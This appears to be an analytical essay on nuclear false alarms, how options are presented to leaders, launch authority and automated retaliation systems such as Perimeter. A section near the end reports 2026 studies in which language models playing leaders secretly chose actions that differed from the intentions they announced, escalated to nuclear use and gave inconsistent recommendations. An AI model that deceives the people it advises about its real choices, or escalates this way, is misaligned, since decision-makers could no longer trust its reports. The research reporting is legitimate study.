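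At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's command center connected William Odom, Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant, to a threat assessment conference. Data from one of three West Coast radars indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call, code-named NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but did not; no second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing.

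Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. But that phrase might mean only that the radar was working. A few weeks earlier, another radar had accurately tracked an object and reported the track with high confidence, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit.

Hart and Goldwater similarly attributed the October alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look less probable, and that the cause might never be certain. The senators reported a year later and may have had better information. If they didn't, the duty officer correctly rejected an alarm whose cause is still unknown.

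### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the data somehow reached its own live warning screens and those at SAC and the Pentagon. The simulation looked like a real attack, so officers could reject it only by comparing it with data from the sensors.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom forwarded Brown's report on the incident for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites were working normally, and neither they nor the radars had detected any launches. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

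The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline gives the same time but reports the opposite conclusion, that an attack was under way. The headline is probably missing the word "no", because the rest of the evidence indicates that NORAD rejected the warning.

By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts disagree about what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces went to higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's account is probably more reliable because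 he gave it in a secret report to the president less than two weeks after the event, although he had an interest in defending his department. Bomber crews did go to their planes during the false alarms of June 1980, and later writers may have confused those alarms with this one.

NORAD had seen the danger of running tests on its live computer. It had asked for a separate one but was refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive. After the false alarm, NORAD's commander still couldn't tell whether a person, the computer or both had caused the mistake.

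### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about the November alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA. In his version, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) adds that Brzezinski intended to recommend immediate retaliation.

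Odom's notes cast doubt on this. In his cover note of November 21, he told Brzezinski that Carter should have a chance to read Brown's longer report, "if only for the record". That would be a strangely casual remark to a man he had recently woken with news of an all-out attack. But the National Security Archive quotes him as writing about the alarm of June 3, 1980, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, so three telephone calls would fit into it more easily than into the six minutes in Brown's report. The missile counts that night included 220 and 2,020, fairly close to the numbers in Gates's story.

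Brzezinski or Gates may therefore have merged two incidents. But Gates also wrote that someone had loaded exercise tapes into the computer, which fits only the November alarm. The story is weak evidence that this alarm came within a minute of reaching the president.

### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared the messages randomly replaced some zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and continued to show no missiles.

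The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. In one, on May 28, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while a screen at the Pentagon's alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared too quickly for anyone to act on them.

The alarm of June 3 lasted much longer. The table combines Brown's account with times from *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980).

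| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles |
| About 13 | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference |
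| Soon afterward | The false data showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed |
| About 25 | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command began launching its airborne command post |
| 32 | The conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

SAC's duty controller followed the rules then in force. SAC's commander later told the crews to shut down their engines but stay on board.

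The two main accounts give different reasons for the threat assessment conference. Brown's memo places it after the display of 220 missiles and a request for NORAD's assessment, which makes it look like a response to a worsening alarm. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called it to end the incident. The 220 missiles may have prompted the conference even if its purpose was to end the incident. Budura's times support Hart and Goldwater on the purpose, since an officer who still feared that missiles were coming would hardly have waited about 12 minutes to bring in more senior people.

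Whatever the reason, convening the conference was enough to launch the Pacific Command's aircraft, which stayed in the air for several hours. Budura also recorded that, during the conference, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles.

The crew of the president's own airborne command post, near Washington, taxied into position for takeoff. The Pentagon's senior watch officer kept the plane on the ground because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, according to a fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection. The Pacific Command, by contrast, responded to the level of the conference.

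Technicians then added a program to catch the error. The fault returned on June 6, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause, and the program didn't catch it quickly. This time, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate command center's showed 2,020. SAC's rules had not changed since the same kind of false alarm three days earlier, so it started its bombers' engines again. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. The president's command post didn't move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

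### The corrections of 1980

The simplest way to correct a false alarm was by telephone. SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon's command center kept a voice circuit open at all times, so an officer whose screen showed missiles could immediately ask whether the others saw them too.

NORAD also stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings and added a screen that showed its officers what they were sending to other command posts. An alarm sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning message went out. In September 1980, NORAD opened a separate test facility. There had been no money for such a facility before November 1979.

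NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software to reduce false alarms. Brown told Carter that the switch would leave officers without some of the displays they used for detailed attack assessment.

The most important change was to SAC's instructions. On June 13, 1980, Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that SAC still had to raise the bombers' alert status on any warning, however unlikely, because it no longer kept armed bombers in the air and the crews needed time to escape. By July 21, Budura was describing a stricter rule, under which SAC would not prepare its bombers until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in a threat, or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater described the order more loosely, as a comparison with direct sensor data.

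Under the old rule, a single bad circuit could cause the whole alert force to start its engines. The new rule made that much less likely, but in a real attack it might use up part of the few minutes the crews had to take off.

Investigators never fully proved that the chip was responsible. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make it fail again in tests. The message format and the alert rule were still worth changing, because a different fault could have caused the same false alarm.

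### Real rockets, misread

Two alarms began with real launches. The first was on the night of March 14, 1980, when a Soviet training missile launched from the Kuril Islands seemed able to reach North America. Odom wrote that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and that the president's airborne command post started rolling as the conference began. The conference ended five minutes later, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have been able to avoid the conference, but that they were prudent to call it. He counted two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four.

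In January 1995, Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. He said afterward that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service. Of the alarms described here, only this one is known to have reached a national leader while it was under way. Activating the system falls far short of ordering a strike, and Yeltsin may have had political reasons to publicize it.

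A second sensor would have been little help in either case, because it would only have confirmed that there was a rocket.

### What Petrov could decide

The most famous false alarm occurred on September 26, 1983. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) describes Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring the computers that sifted satellite data for American missile launches. The computers reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged this to be a false alarm, which was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

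Petrov, who is often said to have prevented a nuclear war, had no power to start one. He could decide only what to tell his superiors, and accounts differ about what he told them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) states that he did not report an attack and was officially reprimanded for breaking protocol. In Orlando's account he did nothing. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (2026), a paper from the Irregular Warfare Center, states that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. If that is right, his superiors could have questioned his assessment.

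Orlando believes that these superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had reported an attack, because relations with Washington were so tense. This is possible, but nobody can know. The superiors would have had a report of only five missiles, from satellites alone. Ground radars can't see over the horizon, so they could not have confirmed or contradicted the report for several minutes. In October 1979, an American duty officer with a high-confidence report from one radar chose to wait for a second report, and the Soviet commanders might have done the same. But Soviet commanders worried more about a surprise attack in 1983 than American officers did in 1979.

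Petrov judged the alarm to be false mainly because five missiles were far too few for an effective first strike and he knew that the warning system was new and little tested. His judgment was sound, but this evidence was weak and could not rule out a real launch. Another officer could reasonably have passed the warning on.

### Safeguards or luck

Brown thought the November 1979 alarm showed that the safeguards worked, and told Carter that "the system corrects errors" before they lead to dangerous consequences. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because officers judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. A commentator at the defense website Warrior Maven cites their report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated". He says that nobody he has met in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars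 knew of a president being asked to consider using nuclear weapons.

The alarms of November and June fit this view well. Officers at several command posts independently found the mistakes using sensor data that didn't pass through the faulty equipment, so the result didn't depend on one unusually calm person. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out that starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from sending it to attack.

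According to the National Security Archive's summary of his book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the circumstances were also favorable. In his view, officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in U.S.-Soviet relations. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting they had designed parts of the command system badly.

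By a rough estimate, a 32-minute computer fault at a random time in the first half of 1980 had about a 1 percent chance of overlapping with a possible threat that duty officers were still assessing. This assumes that each of the 69 possible threats they discussed in that period remained uncertain for ten minutes. NORAD told the senators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If every such fault lasted as long as the one on June 3, the chance of at least one overlap in ten years would be about 24 percent. Most faults were probably shorter, so the real figure should be lower. An overlap wouldn't have caused a war, but it would have taken away the officers' best evidence, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

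Bruce Blair thought that adding the option of launching under attack to American war plans in the late 1970s weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already landed.

False alarms also raised the question of how the other side would react. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a chain reaction. An American defense official could only answer that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

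Petrov's case best supports the view that luck prevented a war. The Stanley Center, an American policy organization, argues that another officer might well have trusted the computers and reported an attack. But that would mean luck prevented a war only if that officer's superiors would also have believed the report.

Orlando argues that people prevented disaster by departing from procedure out of doubt, fear and caution, which the article's title calls "user error." Petrov's case fits, if he did break protocol, and so does that of the duty officer who declined to start the NUCFLASH call in October 1979. The other American alarms don't fit. In June 1980, officers checked the sensors and conferred as procedure required, and the military wrote better procedures afterward. An officer who departs from procedure could also dismiss a real attack.

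Brown also worried about that second danger. In his June 1980 memo, he called the computer problem "very serious" and said he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the argument that safeguards stop false alarms. In peacetime, officers found the mistake quickly and reliably when a computer was at fault and the sensors were working. The evidence that safeguards work is much weaker for alarms that began in the sensors, where the outcome could depend on one officer's willingness to wait, and there is hardly any for alarms during a serious crisis.

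### The nine alarms compared

| Alarm | What failed | How far it travelled | Who stopped it, and on what evidence | Already in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar system took the moon for missiles | NORAD | Radar station, which identified the moon | Nothing recorded |
| October 3, 1979 | Radar reported a missile; cause disputed | Threat assessment conference | Pentagon duty officer; no second radar confirmed it | Nothing recorded |
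| November 9, 1979 | Test data reached live screens | Threat assessment conference, possibly Brzezinski | Officers at several posts; sensors showed no launches | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| March 14, 1980 | Real missiles with an unclear path | Threat assessment conference | Officers at NORAD and the Pentagon; missiles came down in Kamchatka | SAC changed readiness; the president's command post began to roll |
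| May 28, 1980 | NORAD message equipment | Screens at two command posts | Duty officers; the display vanished in six seconds | Nothing |
| June 3, 1980 | NORAD message equipment | Threat assessment conference | Officers at several posts; no sensor detections and inconsistent numbers | Bomber engines started; the Pacific command post took off |
| June 6, 1980 | NORAD message equipment | Missile display conference | NORAD; no sensor detections | Bomber engines started |
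| September 1983 | Satellites took sunlight for missiles | Petrov, perhaps army headquarters | Petrov; too few missiles and a new system | Nothing recorded |
| January 1995 | Research rocket taken for a possible attack | Yeltsin | Unclear | Yeltsin's mobile command system |

Nine cases are too few to show that the next alarm would end the same way. Even if all nine were independent, a record of no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 28 percent per alarm. They weren't all independent, since three came from the same faulty equipment.

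The sample also has survivorship bias. If officers had failed to stop one of these alarms and a nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to compile the table. Any surviving historian would therefore expect to find a perfect record, whether the safeguards were excellent or poor.

Secrecy further distorts the record. Six of the nine alarms occurred in a span of about eight months during Carter's presidency, for which the government has released many White House papers. The false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis were almost unknown for decades. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts, but few details are public. In June 1980, Brown advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" and to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. The Soviet and Russian cases rest mostly on what participants chose to say later,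 so we can't tell from the table whether Moscow had fewer false alarms than Washington or disclosed fewer.

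## Choosing a response and giving the order

The question of whether to use nuclear weapons reaches the leader once a warning has passed assessment, or when a war is going badly enough for someone to propose a nuclear strike. The leader is then presented with options and may authorize a strike, the two steps most people have in mind when they ask who controls nuclear weapons. Other people decide which options the leader sees, and some governments have also arranged for their forces to fire without a new decision by the leader.

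### From a war plan to a short menu

Because no president could read the full American war plan in a crisis, planners condense it into a list of options. A military aide stays near the president at all times, carrying a version of that list in a briefcase. Robert Patterson, who carried the briefcase for Bill Clinton, compared choosing an option to ordering from a diner's breakfast menu.

A report on presidential authority in The Republic of Agora (2025) reviewed each administration's experience and found that plans for total nuclear war horrified presidents, who asked for additional, smaller options. In 1974, for example, Nixon signed a directive telling the Pentagon to prepare limited strikes.

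A longer list of options gives the president more to decide, but it also gives more discretion to whoever presents it. STRATCOM's commander has about a minute for the briefing in Blair's timetable, and has to choose which options to mention, in what order, which drawbacks to stress and what to recommend. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that the list of options itself can bias a president who is short of time. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf, quoted in Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world*, worries that if the president gives an opinion first, advisers may not want to contradict it.

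### What the list does to the choice

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults that tested how much a list of options can affect a choice. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. They could continue the war or shorten it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half read that the strike would kill about 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill about 2 million. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes on the list.

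| Strike on the first list | Chose it at first | Chose either strike later | Chose the smaller strike later | Chose the larger strike later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, and both groups ended with the same three choices, but 32 percent of the first group chose a nuclear strike, compared with 40 percent of the second. The likely reason is that people in the first group had already considered the smaller strike, and most of those who had turned it down stuck to their answer. People in the second group first saw it next to an option 20 times worse, and one of them wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain."

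These figures can support arguments both for and against showing presidents fewer small options. Suppose a randomly chosen participant made the decision for the country. In the second group, adding the smaller strike would raise the chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points but reduce the average number of Iranians killed by the bomb from about 550,000 to 137,000. In the first group, adding the larger strike would hardly change the chance of nuclear use but would more than triple the average number killed, from about 32,000 to 108,000. Someone who thinks a war could stay limited therefore has a good reason to want the smaller option available, while someone who thinks any nuclear use would probably lead to more should care most about the chance that a weapon is used at all.

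The downsides that a briefer mentions also matter. About one in seven participants chose a strike when the article described only political opposition to the war, but more than one in five did when they read that 100 American troops would die. Slovic and colleagues ran the version without troop deaths a month after the others, so this comparison is slightly less reliable.

The participants were not leaders. They faced no incoming missiles and no time pressure, and no lives depended on their answers. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a president would choose a nuclear strike. It is better evidence that the order of options can change people's answers, including a president's, because there is no obvious reason why holding office would prevent this effect.

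### Whether waiting is on the list

A president can always decline to strike, but a briefing may not present this as an option. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, used a survey experiment to test whether leaving it out matters. More people declined to launch when the list of options included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, which gives no figures. Many of those who changed would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they had wanted to refuse all along but didn't think of it under pressure. She wants every briefing to include the option not to launch and present it as prominently as the strikes.

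Accounts differ on whether real briefings already present waiting as an option. The Deccan Herald article describes advisers offering a range from doing nothing to a full attack. Even when waiting is included, a commander could mention it briefly and spend the rest of the one-minute briefing on strikes.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation to approximate the president's situation more closely. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that holds the president's identification codes. Participants put on a headset, played the president and learned that missiles were on their way. They had only minutes to decide how to respond before the attack could destroy the American missiles in their silos.

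Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two "controlled observations", in which researchers watch what people do without comparing different treatments, and collected the data in late 2021. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to the project page of Princeton SGS, a university research program on nuclear policy.

Most participants struck back, but accounts differ on how many. Kütt told The Guardian in late 2021 that the great majority had chosen one of the three retaliatory options and very few had decided not to respond, according to ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a repost of the newspaper's report. The Guardian's own reporter rejected all three options and chose to wait for the impact. Riles says in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds launched, even though the simulation included warnings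 of uncertainty and possible false alarms. That leaves a third who did not launch, which is hard to reconcile with Kütt's "very few". Kütt may have been describing only the early participants, or the two figures may cover different groups.

No published paper appears to give both the number of participants and the results for each group. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and said afterward, so other researchers may be able to work these out. Until then, it is safe to say only that a clear majority launched.

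The participants' reasons may be more informative than the percentage. Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on the language and habits they had learned, and talked about protecting military assets before human survival. The simulation encouraged this by basing its deadline on when the silos would be hit. It also listed three ways to strike, and the Guardian reporter had to reject the list to wait. Weiner's later finding suggests that such a list would produce more launches. Students playing president for the first time also lack a real president's practice and advisers, although presidents rarely rehearse this decision either.

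### AI in planning

Software could influence the menu of options long before a crisis, by matching weapons to targets, estimating deaths or drafting the text the president sees. STRATCOM has disclosed little about this. In October 2024, its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His statement rules out a machine replacing the president, but leaves open whether software ranks the options or selects which ones the president sees.

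Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do such work because they can read and write plans in ordinary language. Two 2026 studies tested how these models behave when the subject is nuclear war.

### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only that model of the change.

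The models played 21 games over 329 turns. Each model played 12 games against rivals and one against itself, so it has 14 results, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
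| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

The first column may overstate actual use, because a model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike would count as having passed the lower level. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 chose its two all-out wars. In the main text, Payne attributes them to the accident rule, which raised two lesser nuclear moves to the maximum, but some footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice.

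No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a model made a move at the nuclear level, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six results from open-ended games and in all eight from games with a time limit. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, it is worrying for nuclear planning, where time is often the main constraint, because a model that gave cautious advice in an unhurried test could give different advice in a crisis.

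### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler format with many more trials. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight language models recommended a course of action from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the choices were to hold back, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

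The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of escalation answers and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

A more serious problem for anyone seeking advice is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 percent of escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A president who saw only one of those answers would not know that another attempt might have produced the opposite advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

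The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

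### Why neither study predicts a leader's choice

The two studies seem to disagree about how readily language models use nuclear weapons, partly because a model has many chances to use them in a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model making 16 independent choices at 1.9 percent per decision, the highest rate in the benchmark, would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26 percent of games. Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since his models played leaders in a contest that one side had to win, while models in the benchmark made a single recommendation.

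No human leader took part in either study. Payne measured how models act when they are in charge, an arrangement no government has proposed. Jensen and colleagues measured what models recommend, but not how leaders respond to those recommendations. A president might ignore an aggressive suggestion, or might adopt a mild one too quickly because it came with a fluent explanation. Neither study collected human answers to the same problems, so we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than officials would have been.

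The formats also leave out much of what advisers do. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the benchmark's questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation, often combining options or attaching conditions. A system that a military had adapted with its own documents and instructions might behave differently.

A more useful experiment would give former officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and vary the order of the model's options. Slovic's results suggest that the order could affect their choices even if every option were sound.

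### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. Neither the defense secretary nor Congress can veto the order. Bunk's essay *The President's Weapon* points out that this authority covers an unprovoked first strike as well as retaliation. When The New York Times asked Donald Trump whether anything could constrain his power in the world, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind." He was talking about power in general, but his answer is close to an accurate description of the rules for nuclear orders.

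The safeguards at this step verify the caller's identity. An officer at the Pentagon's command center challenges the caller, who answers with a code from the card. A correct answer shows that the caller has the president's card, but not that the president is sober, well informed or right. Even the identity check has failed. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Clinton, wrote that an aide lost track of the president's codes for months.

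Daniel Post, who co-wrote Slovic's study and used to advise STRATCOM on strikes, thinks speed is the only good argument for leaving the decision to one person. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he suggests requiring the president to consult the cabinet, the military and the National Security Council when a decision isn't urgent. That would leave the response to an incoming attack as it is and slow down a deliberate first strike. Members of Congress have introduced bills that go further and would bar a first strike unless Congress had declared war, but none has passed.

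### Whether a commander can refuse

In November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. General Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, testified that the military must follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones, including orders to use nuclear weapons. To be legal, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Kehler said that if he had doubts about an order, he would have told the president, "I'm not ready to proceed."

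A senator asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he didn't know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the same hearing that a president could respond by replacing the commander or the defense secretary. A few days later, General John Hyten, who ran STRATCOM at the time, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and the two of them would work out a legal alternative.

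The generals were therefore describing a real but narrow right to object. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, so a commander would have to argue that an approved plan had become illegal in the particular circumstances. The law also gives a commander no ground for refusing a legal order because it is unwise, even if it would be disastrous.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified alongside Kehler, said that if the military wakes the president with news of an attack, everyone already knows why they are talking about nuclear weapons, and there is hardly any time to object. But if the president wakes the military, officers will want to know why. Objections are therefore more likely to stop an impulsive first strike than a response to a false warning.

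Advisers have tried to insert themselves into the process without any legal power to do so. In January 2021, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley, reminded officers at the Pentagon's command center that the procedures included him. He later told Congress that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command. A president in a hurry could have left him out. The crews who receive the order have even less basis than advisers for questioning it.

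### Launch authority in other states

Other governments divide the authority differently, and some have published very little about it. In Britain, the decision belongs to the prime minister.

| State | Who can authorize nuclear use | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president, under published policy | Whether the order needs the cooperation of the defense minister or the chief of the General Staff |
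| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the nuclear forces directly | Whether Xi can decide alone |
| France | The president; the chief of the defense staff carries out the order | How much advisers take part |
| India | A political council under the prime minister | How the council would meet or agree during an attack |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister | How far civilians could overrule the army |

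Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the command system. Analysts disagree about whether the president can send a valid order without one of the other two. If a second person has to act, that person could refuse, which would be a stronger check than anything in the American system. But the coup of August 1991 showed a weakness in the arrangement. The plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his communications, and one of them was the defense minister, who had a briefcase of his own.

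Formally, India and Pakistan give several people a chance to object. India can use a slower process because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan has a committee headed by a civilian, but that may not mean civilians are in control. In November 2025, its Parliament amended the constitution to create a new commander for the nuclear forces, who must come from the army.

### Orders given in advance

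Predelegation moves the judgment from the leader to a subordinate and from the crisis to an earlier, calmer time. Eisenhower approved it in principle in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior American commanders had written instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or if they couldn't reach him. The National Security Archive has published many of the documents.

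Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president because the Soviets would be tempted to attack Washington if doing so could prevent any American response. But his instructions let commanders judge whether an attack was serious enough and whether they had tried hard enough to reach the president. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a major Soviet attack and couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own, but Kennedy left the authority in place.

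In 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers found that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, standing instructions called for an all-out nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if China had nothing to do with it. The instructions had been in force for years, but the advisers thought them indefensible once they read them closely. That October, Johnson changed them so that the response would depend on the attack, and a conventional attack would not trigger a nuclear one. It isn't public whether any American commander today has the authority to order a nuclear response if the president is dead or missing.

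A North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces, but calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would start the strike, or who would judge that the danger was great enough.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to address the same problem. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, and it went into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a missile forces officer who worked on it, and from interviews with other Soviet veterans.

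In their accounts, Perimeter stayed off until leaders who feared an attack switched it on. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using sensors that measured light, radiation and ground shaking. If it found them, it would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it could not, the authority to launch would pass to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire special rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

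The designers had considered a fully automatic version with no crew. Soviet veterans disagree about how automatic the system became, but Yarynich maintained that the military rejected that version and kept people in the bunker.

It is harder to know how much those people could decide. If their instructions were to launch whenever all the conditions were met, they were only following a checklist. But Yarynich told the journalist David Hoffman that a young officer who felt the ground shaking and knew his country had been destroyed might see no point in firing. If he was right, the crew could still use their own judgment, whatever their instructions said. Nobody could have tested this in a drill, because the officers would have known that their country had not been destroyed.

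Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader with an uncertain warning and a few minutes to decide could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the warning proved true. This is an advantage over launching on warning, since a false alarm produces no explosions for the sensors to detect. But that advantage depends on the sensors and the communication checks working in conditions nobody has experienced. A single nuclear explosion from an accident or a terrorist attack, combined with a communications failure in a crisis, could look like the start of a war.

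Karakaev, the Russian missile commander, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. He didn't describe its crew, and Russia may have changed the system greatly since Yarynich worked on it.

### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Giving up control could help a leader deter an enemy. The enemy may doubt that the leader would start a nuclear war over a small ally, but it has less reason to doubt that a machine would launch if the leader can't stop it. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in 2025 with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. According to Payne's summary, threats backed by automated systems may be more credible precisely because they reduce human control.

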